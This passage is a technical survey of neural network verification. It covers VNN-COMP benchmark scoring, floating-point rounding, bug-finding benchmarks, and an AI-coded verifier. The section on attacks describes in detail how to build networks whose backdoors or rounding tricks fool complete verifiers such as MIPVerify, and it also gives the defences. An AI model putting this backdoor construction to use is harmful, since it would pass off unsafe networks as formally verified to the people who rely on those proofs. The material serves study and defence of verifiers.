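Some proposers remove easy instances before submitting a benchmark. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that plain CROWN could verify. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the benchmark's instances, but this does not mean it would solve 80% of ordinary test images.

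A solve rate on a filtered benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers but is a poor guide to how often one will succeed in practice. To build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, and only 5% timed out after 1,000 seconds. He then selected 60 instances with a range of running times, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these 60, more than any other tool.

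### When nobody knows the right answer

The organisers do not know the correct answer to most instances in advance, so they can usually detect a wrong unsat result only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

If the organisers caught every mistake, the large penalty would mean that guessing unsat gained a tool points on average only when it was more than 15/16 (about 94%) sure. If some mistakes go unnoticed, that threshold is lower.

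A tool can score well without proving anything. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and may answer unsat if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 they helped it score 100 on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and one whose networks have only two inputs. SobolBox's unsat answers there were probably right, because other tools gave the same number of them.

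The vision transformer benchmark is more worrying because a wrong unsat is unlikely to be exposed. The benchmark excludes nearly every image for which a strong attack could find a counterexample. ACT answered unsat on all 200 instances and scored 100, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and therefore scored 61.5. ACT may have been right every time, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and Marabou gave unsound answers on vision transformers in 2024. Excluding ACT's result from this benchmark would not change the order of the final ranking.

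The number of errors also depends on which counterexamples the organisers accept. For 2025 they published a second set of results in which they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one part in a million. Kaulen and colleagues report that this raised SobolBox's count of wrong answers from 55 to 437, but Wu (2025) noted in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the only change to the official ranking was a swap between fifth and sixth place.

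### What the organisers plan to change

The organisers recognise most of these problems. Ladner and colleagues propose less tuning, stricter tests of soundness, and scored benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. They also want to judge tools against known answers where they exist. In the longer term, they hope to require a proof with every unsat answer.

The 2025 report contains almost the same list, so progress has been slow. Progress is also difficult to track, partly because, as Brix and colleagues point out in their review, developers tune some tools heavily for one year's benchmarks, so running an old tool on new benchmarks would be an unfair comparison.

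Requiring proofs would address the weakest part of the scoring, since a wrong unsat could be caught even if no other tool found a counterexample. But the requirement would be hard to introduce because Marabou's certificates are large and have narrow coverage. An optional track for tools that produce proofs might be a more realistic first step.

### Reproducing a result

In 2026 the organisers released their evaluation platform, vnn-eval-platform, as open-source software. It can run on a private server, where it executes each tool in a Docker container, an isolated software environment, using the same procedure as the competition. To reproduce a result:

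1. Find the tool's competition code in the 2026 report, which gives a repository for nearly every tool and an exact version for most.
2. Get the networks, properties and time limits from the public benchmark repository.
3. Submit the tool and one benchmark to the local platform, which installs the tool and runs it on each instance.
4. Compare the answers with the organisers' result files, which are also public, along with the scoring scripts.

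ACAS Xu is a good first test because the networks are small. On its first instance, α,β-CROWN returned unsat after 2.37 seconds in the competition. Times will differ on other hardware, so the answers are the best thing to compare first. If the local run returns sat where the competition run returned unsat, one of the two answers is wrong. If the local run times out, the machine may just be slower, and a longer time limit will often let the run finish.

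Some tools need licences other than Gurobi's. CORA and NNV require MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source but has a free academic licence.

The same platform can run a private benchmark, which needs only the networks, the properties and a list of instances. Running several verifiers on this benchmark with their default settings avoids most of the problems with the official ranking, because no developer has tuned a tool for those networks.

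## Floating-point error and what a proof covers

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but rounding affects both their own calculations and the network that people eventually run, so it helps to keep three things apart:

- the real-valued network, which is the mathematical function that the weights define
- the verifier's arithmetic, which estimates bounds on that function with rounded numbers
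- the deployed program, which computes a rounded version of the function on particular hardware

An unsat answer may be wrong for the real-valued network because of rounding errors in the verifier. Even if it is correct for that network, it may be wrong for the deployed program. Researchers have built attacks that exploit each kind of error, and a defence against one often gives no protection against the other.

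### How rounding changes a result

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1, which the computer rounds to 2^24. So (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives the exact answer, 1. The result of floating-point addition therefore depends on the order of the terms.

Leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, each basic floating-point operation has a relative rounding error of at most u = 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. In the worked network, y is the sum of two non-negative numbers, each of which comes from one addition or subtraction, so the computed y is at most (1 + u)² times the exact one. The exact maximum is 2, so the computed value can exceed 2 by at most about 2.4 × 10^-7, which is still well below the limit of 2.5.

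Errors become serious when large numbers cancel. Suppose someone pads the worked network with one layer that computes s = a1 + a2 + K and another that computes y = s − K, where a1 and a2 are the ReLU outputs and K is 33,554,436. With exact arithmetic K cancels and nothing changes. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers of this size are 4 apart. At the input (1, 0), where a1 and a2 are both 1, the result depends on the order of addition:

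| Calculation | s | y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 33,554,438 | 2 |
| 32-bit, (a1 + a2) + K | 33,554,440 | 4 |
| 32-bit, (K + a1) + a2 | 33,554,436 | 0 |

In the second row, the exact sum lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rounding rule returns the one whose last binary digit is zero. The property "y stays below 2.5" holds for the real-valued network but fails in that program.

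Activation functions can also lose properties in floating point that they have in exact arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can decrease, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

### Why one file gives several outputs

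An ONNX file does not fix the order of additions, and programs that run the same file use different orders. A GPU usually divides a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. Libraries can also use different algorithms for the same layer. For a convolution, Cordeiro and colleagues list explicit loops, one large matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and the Winograd method, which needs fewer multiplications. The choice can depend on the workload, so an image may get slightly different scores when processed alone than when processed in a batch of 64. PyTorch has settings that fix the algorithm, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, ONNX Runtime does not.

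Some programs merge neighbouring layers to save time, which replaces two sets of weights with one rounded product. Programs also differ in how they compute exponentials. *TAO* (2025) adds GPU thread scheduling as a source of variation, and mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a given library adds numbers. Knowing this order would make it possible to analyse one deployment exactly, but a driver update or a new GPU could change the order.

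### Attacks on verified networks

#### Trained networks at the edge of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each query into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a commercial solver. They did not touch the weights. Their networks were small image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that they had trained to be robust, and the attack had three steps:

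1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify still called the network robust around it, but would no longer do so if the brightness fell by another 10^-7 or less.
2. They used MIPVerify to find an allowed input at which the correct class had almost no lead left.
3. They added random noise of about 2 × 10^-7 to patches of that input, keeping whatever reduced the lead, until the program misclassified it.

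They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, 320 cases in total. The attack succeeded in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Of these, 32 used the Winograd method, which has larger rounding errors. The original images were not at risk in this way, because the attack first had to find a darker version on the very edge of robustness. Still, each success produced a counterexample inside a region that a complete verifier had declared free of them.

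The attack failed against CROWN because CROWN's bounds are loose. CROWN could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them. Branch and bound removes much of this accidental protection because it keeps splitting until the bounds are just tight enough for a proof.

Jia and Rinard then designed a network for which CROWN's proof did not hold in the deployed program. The network contained a neuron whose largest possible input was exactly zero, so CROWN correctly proved that the neuron never switches on in the real-valued network. In the deployed program, rounding could push the neuron's output above the competing class's fixed score of 10^-7. The construction worked with all five ways of computing convolutions. A final layer could multiply the scores by 10^7 and clip them to between −2 and 2 to make them look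 ordinary.

#### A backdoor that the solver rounds away

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, targeted the verifier's own arithmetic. Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons in a row:

- A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- B = ReLU(1 − 3A), where 3 is one of many slopes they tried
- C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), where ω is larger than 2^53

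When x is at most 0.5, A is 0, B is 1 and C should be ω − ω + 1 = 1. The deployed program adds the bias of 1 last and correctly gets 1. A 64-bit solver that adds the 1 before the two ω terms cancel gets 0 and treats C as always off. The attack used 500 slopes and 17 values of ω, and MIPVerify missed the violation every time with each of Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK.

Neuron C then served as the switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, but a perturbation within the usual robustness radius of 0.1 can activate it. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images had a counterexample, the same as for the original network, when in fact all of them did.

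Less thorough tests of other verifiers also found false proofs. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, classified all 1,000 images it processed as safe. RefinePoly, a mode of the verifier ERAN, is notable because it combines a mixed-integer solver with a bounding method designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic.

| Verifier | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | trained, unaltered | false robustness claims in 82 of 320 cases |
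| CROWN | trained, unaltered | no false claims on the darkened images |
| CROWN | built by the attackers | fooled in all five implementations |
| MIPVerify | MNIST with backdoor | missed the backdoor |
| Neurify | MNIST with backdoor | 1,000 of 1,000 images wrongly "safe" |
| nnenum | MNIST with backdoor | 180 of 980 wrongly "safe", the rest "unknown" |
| ERAN (RefinePoly) | MNIST with backdoor | 33 of 980 wrongly "safe" |
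| ReluVal | three-neuron network | not fooled |

Checking a network for huge weights is not a reliable defence. Zombori and colleagues spread ω over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights, and the attack still worked in over 90% of cases at the smallest ω and in all cases at larger values. A standard gradient attack found the one-pixel backdoor for more than 30% of images but missed a version that needed a pattern of several pixels.

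As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. This barely affects ordinary networks, and the original classifier kept its accuracy and its 4.38% error. In the backdoored network, however, the two copies of ω no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise, C becomes large enough for the verifier to detect, and MIPVerify then found the backdoor for 98.3% of test images. The safest procedure is to approve and deploy the perturbed network. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

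#### Networks that change when deployed

The padded worked network is one such case. A perturbation of one part in a billion changes each K by at most 0.034, so a verifier would still return unsat, and a 32-bit program would round both copies back to K. This can happen even when the verifier's arithmetic is perfect, because its answer about the real-valued network is correct. An attacker could use the same effect to make a network behave well on one machine and misclassify inputs on another that adds in a different order or uses fewer digits. No verifier that analyses only the real-valued network can detect this.

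Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much floating-point error matters for a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness and exact rational arithmetic. The certifier calculates an upper bound L on how quickly the winning class's lead can shrink as the input moves. It declares an image robust if the lead is greater than L times the allowed distance ε. L is usually an overestimate, which leaves some room for rounding error, but not necessarily enough.

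False certificates existed for all three naturally trained 32-bit networks that Murray tried, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. A search over real test images found none at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then added a bias of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much as K cancels in the padded network. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the 32-bit program classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images). The real numbers may be higher because the search could miss false certificates.

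The experiments suggest that rounding error is a small risk for an ordinary trained network with comfortable margins, but a serious one when the weights come from someone who would gain from a false proof.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Outward rounding

A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT offers this when it runs on a CPU. Its 2026 competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU, so those results may not have used this rounding.

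Suppose a verifier has established that a1 + a2 lies between 0 and 2 in the padded network. Working in 32 bits, it rounds the upper limit of s up to K + 4 and finds that y lies between 0 and 4, so it cannot prove that y stays below 2.5. This is the right outcome for a 32-bit program. In 64 bits, the verifier would represent K + 2 exactly and return unsat. Outward rounding guards against errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but it covers the deployed program only if the analysis allows for that program's number format and order of operations. Jia and Rinard note that an analysis of ordinary sums does not cover the Winograd method or low-precision accelerators, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to.

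Allowing for rounding error also makes bounds looser. Murray reports that GPUPoly, the GPU version of ERAN's bounding method, lost most of its 32-bit certificates on most of the networks tested because of this allowance.

Murray's own certifier does better by separating the two problems. It keeps L for the real-valued network, calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region, and requires the lead to cover both. This takes milliseconds per image on a CPU and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements recover most of them. The method currently handles fully connected networks with activations, such as ReLU, that introduce no rounding of their own. A computer has checked the theory, but the Python program that ran the experiments is not verified.

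#### 64-bit runs

Running the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic makes its rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, but takes more time and twice the memory for each number. This is a sensible check on an important 32-bit result, and if the answer changes, the original proof was too fragile to trust. A 64-bit result can still be wrong, as Zombori and colleagues showed by fooling a 64-bit solver just by using larger weights. The check also doesn't cover rounding errors in a network deployed in 32-bit arithmetic.

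#### Safety margins

A less demanding approach is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing by itself, because an attacker can scale up the floating-point errors.

A margin is enough to prove the property for the floating-point program if it exceeds a proven limit on the rounding error. When a program adds n numbers, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values. In the padded network, the absolute values of the four numbers a1, a2, K and −K add up to about 67 million, so the limit is about 12. The available margin is only 0.5, so the property remains unproved for the 32-bit program. The original network needs a margin of only 2.4 × 10^-7.

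The margin by which a verifier proves a property may be much smaller than the margin by which the network satisfies it. Branch and bound discards a subproblem as soon as its bound clears the limit, even by one part in a billion. Requiring every bound to clear the limit by, say, 10^-4 would add little splitting on most networks. This would catch many accidental errors, though it would not stop a determined attacker.

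#### Exact arithmetic and integers

Exact fractions remove rounding from the verifier, but they are slow, as the exact checker for Marabou's proof certificates showed. Murray found that they were also too slow for calculating L on larger networks. Using 64-bit numbers and tracking their rounding error was orders of magnitude faster and still gave a result that was provably never too low. Jia and Rinard note that a fully exact verifier would need to both derive and solve its constraints exactly. Even then, its proof would apply to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no major deep-learning library provides.

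One can instead change the network so that rounding no longer depends on the order of operations. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, so a network that uses 8-bit integers behaves much more consistently across machines. But mainstream verifiers work with real numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that integer networks need different methods, such as solvers that reason about individual bits. Sound and complete verifiers already exist for networks whose weights and activations take only two values.

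#### Verifying the C code

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. General-purpose software verifiers check C programs for bugs and can model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contains one property to check, and the property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

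| Software verifier | Correct answers | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a verifier answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. Most of the wrong answers were reports of bugs that do not exist, and the only false proofs were PeSCo's ten errors. The team that ran the tests also develops ESBMC, but used it unmodified.

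Network size was the main obstacle. The verifiers' average success rate was 42% on single layers and below 10% in every category of whole networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 queries about small control networks from VNN-COMP, and no other verifier solved any. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 queries about another type of network, and ten of those 16 concerned networks with four neurons per layer. Functions such as exponentials were also a problem, because verifiers often lack precise definitions of them. Supplying the C code for these functions removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs, but made some other verifiers perform worse.

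Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong. For now, this approach suits individual layers and very small controllers.

The benchmark also provides limited evidence of how often rounding matters in ordinary queries. Manino and colleagues translated 208 violated properties from VNN-COMP into C and reran the counterexamples. For two properties, none of the known counterexamples still worked. They had no comparable check for the 125 translated properties that verifiers had proved, so they had to assume those still held in C.

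### The 2026 counterexample rule

VNN-COMP has to decide whether a reported counterexample is real, and rounding makes borderline cases hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, including those on the inputs, so the tools were solving a looser problem than the one specified.

Suppose the worked query asks for an input in the square with y ≥ 2.00005. The true maximum of y in the square is 2, so the answer is unsat. If the organisers allow inputs to leave the square by 10^-4, a tool can submit (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002. The organisers would have to accept this counterexample even if another tool had correctly proved that none exists in the square, so both sat and unsat could count as correct.

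In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe how they ran each submitted input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU and sorted the results:

| Input | Output in ONNX Runtime | Result for the tool | Can it refute another tool's unsat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | violates the property exactly | full points | yes |
| inside the region | within 10^-4 of a violation | full points | no |
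| outside the region, even slightly | any | penalty | no |

Under this rule, a tool that submits (1.0001, 0) is penalized. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which falls short of the limit by 0.00005, so a tool that submits it gets full points, as does a tool that answers unsat. The rule can therefore still reward two contradictory answers, but a correct verifier can no longer lose 150 points because of a near miss. This seems a reasonable compromise, since slightly different rounding could lead a tool to compute an output that violates the limit.

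If ONNX Runtime returned 4 for the padded network at (1, 0), that input would count as a full counterexample to "y stays below 2.5", and every tool that had correctly analysed the real-valued network would be penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results depend on the numerical details of the reference program. Fixing that program's version makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation.

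### What a paper should report

Few of these details take more than a line, and without them a reader cannot tell what an unsat answer covers:

- whether the proofs concern the real-valued network or a deployed program and, for a program, its number format, hardware, library versions and batch size
- the verifier's precision, whether it rounds outward, and any tolerances in the verifier or its solver
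- the smallest margin by which any bound cleared its limit, across all subproblems
- the program that confirmed each counterexample, and the tolerance it allowed on inputs and outputs
- who supplied the weights, and the largest values that occur inside the network

The last item matters because both the padded network and Murray's altered classifiers depend on large internal values that later cancel. Zombori and colleagues showed that a network can produce such values even when its individual weights look normal.

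For the original worked network, an adequate statement might be: "The verifier used 32-bit arithmetic without outward rounding and returned unsat for the real-valued network. Every subproblem had an upper bound of at most 2, below the limit of 2.5. A separate calculation shows that rounding in a 32-bit program can add at most 2.4 × 10^-7 to the output."

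## Testing, extending and building a verifier

A programming mistake can also make a verifier return a false unsat. Such mistakes are common in new operations, because each operation needs its own bounding rule and a wrong rule won't necessarily cause a crash. A bad search rule usually just wastes time.

### Adding an operation

auto_LiRPA works out bounds from a model's ordinary forward pass, so most users never write a bounding rule. They need one only when the model contains an operation that the library doesn't know, or when they want tighter bounds. Each operation in the library is a Python class with three main methods:

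- `forward` computes the function.
- `interval_propagate` turns limits on the input into limits on the output.
- `bound_backward` replaces the operation with straight lines during the backward pass.

Take squared ReLU, f(z) = ReLU(z)², which some language models use in place of ReLU. The listing gives the mathematics of all three methods, without the library's own wrapping:

```python
def f(z):
    return torch.relu(z) ** 2

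def interval(l, u):
    return f(l), f(u)

def lines(l, u, p):
    s = (f(u) - f(l)) / (u - l)        # needs u > l
    p = p.clamp(min=0)
    lower = (2 * p, -p ** 2)           # slope, intercept
    upper = (s, f(l) - s * l)
    return lower, upper

def backward_upper(A, d, l, u, p):
    (sl, tl), (su, tu) = lines(l, u, p)
    pos, neg = A.clamp(min=0), A.clamp(max=0)
    return pos * su + neg * sl, d + (pos * tu + neg * tl).sum(-1)
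```

The interval rule is valid because f never decreases. It would be wrong for z², since the endpoints of [-2, 1] give 4 and 1 but the minimum on that interval is 0.

The upper line is the chord between the ends of the graph. Squared ReLU curves upwards, so the chord never falls below it. The lower line, 2pz − p², is the tangent at z = p. If z is positive, the function exceeds the line by (z − p)², which is never negative. If z is negative, f is 0 and the line is at most 0, provided that p is at least 0. The verifier can therefore tune p as α-CROWN tunes its slopes, but it must keep p at or above zero. On the range [-3, -1], p = −1 would give a "lower bound" of 1 for a function that is 0 everywhere, and an optimiser that maximises the lower bound would move p towards −1.

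If both neurons of the worked network use squared ReLU, the true maximum of y is 4, at (1, 1). The chord of squared ReLU on [-2, 2] is z + 2, so y ≤ z1 + z2 + 4 = 2·x1 + 4. This gives an upper bound of 6, compared with 8 from interval arithmetic.

Now suppose that the developer started from the ReLU class and forgot to change the upper line, which is z/2 + 1 on this range. The query asks whether y stays below 3.5:

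| Upper line | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z + 2 (correct) | 6 | undecided, so the search continues |
| z/2 + 1 (copied from ReLU) | 3 | unsat, although y = 4 at (1, 1) |

The developer's own tests could easily miss this. The copied line is valid for every unstable neuron with u ≤ 1, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. A test on small input ranges would therefore pass. A test of the whole verifier might also pass, since the gradient attack would find (1, 1) before the faulty rule ran.

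Two other mistakes are easy to make. The first is mixing up the upper and lower lines when a weight is negative. A test on the worked network would not catch this, because its output weights are all positive and its upper bound never uses the lower lines. The second is failing to handle equal lower and upper limits, which make the chord's slope 0/0. The computer stores this as NaN ("not a number"), and an ordering comparison with NaN is always false. A verifier that keeps a subproblem only if its lower bound is at most zero would then discard one that it had never settled.

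You can check the squared ReLU bounds against auto_LiRPA, which can already bound the same function as a ReLU followed by a square. For an unstable neuron, the best lines from that method are the same as the ones above. If the two versions differ, one of them has a bug or a badly chosen tangent.

### Adding a search rule

A branching heuristic only has to score the undecided neurons. A bad score makes the search tree larger but can't produce a false proof, as long as the children together cover everything in their parent. If one child has z1 ≤ 0 and a typo gives the other z1 ≥ 0.1, the verifier will miss any counterexample with z1 between 0 and 0.1, and could report a false proof.

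Cuts need more care, because an invalid cut can make a verifier prove something false, just as a wrong line can. In the original worked network, the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1.5 would let a verifier conclude that y stays below 1.6, although y reaches 2.

Some of the smaller tools in the 2026 competition are good for trying out such ideas. In the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Bright's developers emphasise that users can plug in their own branching heuristics. SuperSimple is deliberately minimal and well documented, and n2v is a fully open-source Python successor to NNV. A new heuristic is best judged by the number of queries it solves and its total time on networks not used to design it, since a smaller tree can still take longer to search.

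### Checking the rules

The simplest test of a bounding rule is to run the network on random inputs and check that every value falls inside the bounds. With the copied ReLU line, about 2% of random inputs in the square give y above 3, the supposed limit. Checking each neuron against its own line detects the error more often, because about 13% of inputs violate one of the two lines. It also exposes errors that slack elsewhere would hide at the output, and it needs no counterexample to any property. ACT includes a check of this kind, based on work by Liu and Sui (2026). It compares sampled runs with the bounds from its abstract analysis to find unsound code.

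Sampling becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows, because the largest violations tend to be near corners that random points rarely approach. It helps to also test the ends of each range and the input where the linear bound is tightest.

A constraint solver can instead check the rule for all ranges at once. For the copied line, the question is whether numbers l < 0 < u and a z between them exist with

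ReLU(z)² > u(z − l)/(u − l).

Such numbers exist, for example l = −2 and u = z = 2, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. For the correct chord, the solver would find none, which proves the line valid. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of proof. Developers write their rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a procedure called ProveSound reduces the rules' soundness, for networks of any architecture, to queries for a standard solver.

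This would catch the copied line before anyone ran it. But the proof covers only the rule as written in that language, and a separate PyTorch implementation could still differ from it. A bug found in auto_LiRPA shows how small such a difference can be.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

The bug was in average pooling, which replaces each window of values with its average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves at each step. *SoundnessBench* reports that auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the two were equal, and gave unsound bounds without warning when they were not.

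Suppose an average-pooling layer has a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 3. Given five values, it averages the first and second, then the fourth and fifth. A rule that assumed a stride of 2 would also produce two outputs, so nothing would crash, but it would calculate the second output from the third and fourth values. If the fifth value can be anything from 0 to 1 and the rest are 0, the layer's second output can reach 0.5, but the rule would give it an upper bound of 0. PyTorch's pooling layers set the stride equal to the kernel size by default, so ordinary models would seldom trigger the error.

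#### How the networks are built

Finding this kind of bug requires a sat query that attacks cannot solve, because if an attack solves it, the verifier returns the correct answer before reaching the faulty code. SoundnessBench provides networks trained specifically for this purpose.

They began with random inputs and random labels. For each of 26 networks they picked ten inputs and planted a counterexample near each one, moving every coordinate by at least 98% of the allowed distance. Ten more inputs had no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every answer was sat. Training then had two conflicting goals:

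- The network had to misclassify each planted point, but only just. The loss stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01, because larger leads made the point easier for an attack to find.
- The network had to classify everything else near the 20 inputs correctly. Gradient attacks looked for errors throughout training, and the loss included the attack points from the last 300 rounds, since training only on the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress.

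Afterwards the team ran a much stronger gradient attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack. These missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two networks examined more closely, the planted points lay on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from an input that the network classified correctly, in regions that extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. An attack can therefore search most of such a region without finding a counterexample. A lead of around 0.01 in the scores is still far larger than ordinary rounding error, so a false unsat here is almost certainly due to a bug.

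#### What the tests found

Each verifier had 100 seconds per query. The table shows how many hidden counterexamples fell in regions that a verifier claimed to have proved safe:

| Verifier | Networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
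| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | vision transformers | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou (2024 version), PyRAT | all they supported | 0 |

No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected or plain convolutional networks, which people verify most often. The auto_LiRPA developers fixed the pooling bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

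α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA. SuperSimple uses it too. When these tools agree that a query is unsat, they provide much less than three independent confirmations, so anyone who cross-checks an important result should pick a second verifier with a different bounding library.

A clean record also means little if a tool verifies few queries, because it has had few chances to make a mistake. On networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT verified 25% of the queries without planted counterexamples, while the 2024 version of Marabou and α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting each verified 45%. Once a test exposes a bug, the tool DelBugV can shrink the network to a smaller one that still triggers it, which makes the cause easier to find.

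The competition has its own SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposes. Kaulen and colleagues reported that every instance in the 2025 version was sat. Any unsat answer was therefore wrong, but developers could also know the correct answers in advance. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, one of them residual, and its published description no longer includes the statement that every instance is sat.

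### Tests built from logic puzzles

The correct answers in SAT ReLU are known because its queries are built from logic formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. Each formula was converted into a network with one hidden layer and a query that is sat exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A network for v variables and c clauses has c + 2v hidden neurons. This fits the encoding from the NP-completeness proof, which uses one neuron per clause and two per variable. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, so the query requires it to be at most 0.

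Rounding hardly matters with that encoding. If a formula is unsatisfiable, the first output is at most 0 for every choice of zeros and ones, so the competition's output tolerance of 10^-4 cannot cause a near miss to be accepted as a counterexample.

Unlike SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU also has 50 queries known to be unsat, so it can reveal when a verifier misses proofs it should find. But its networks contain only fully connected layers and ReLU, so it could not have exposed the pooling bug.

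Manino and colleagues apply the same idea to software verifiers in NeuroCodeBench 2.0.

### What the 2026 error counts mean

Ladner and colleagues' penalty counts for the regular track include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. Here they are next to the answers that the organisers accepted:

| Tool | Penalties | Accepted sat | Accepted unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 0 | 254 |
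| NeuralSAT | 94 | 998 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 695 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,007 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 759 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 355 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 898 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 1,161 | 1,947 |

PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright also had no penalties.

Agate's row is consistent with the late bug in its counterexample output. Agate received no credit for sat answers, and its gradient attack could plausibly have found 955 counterexamples. Its search may have been mostly correct, with the errors introduced in the last step before it wrote each answer to the file. Its developer, David Shriver, has since fixed the bug and extended the test suite.

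A few lines of code that run each counterexample through ONNX Runtime and return "unknown" if the check fails would have prevented most of the damage. The competition's scoring doesn't penalize "unknown". The early-stage verifier ny, written in Rust by alabsystems, re-executes every counterexample this way before reporting it.

SobolBox has only two penalties even though it bases its unsat answers on sampling rather than proof. Penalties count only the mistakes that somebody exposed, so they are a poor way to rank tools by soundness. Vibecheck has no penalties, which is encouraging but does not show that its code is free of bugs.

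### Vibecheck

Vibecheck is the best evidence so far on whether AI can write a competitive verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they instructed an AI rather than writing the code themselves. Bak described the work in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

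It came second in both tracks of the competition. In the regular track, it solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which has years of published research behind it.

Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that were already in the literature: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slopes optimised in the style of α-CROWN. The exception may be its branch and bound on the GPU, which the developers call "maybe new". Their uncertainty suggests that an agent can now produce a fast algorithm before its users know whether it has already been published.

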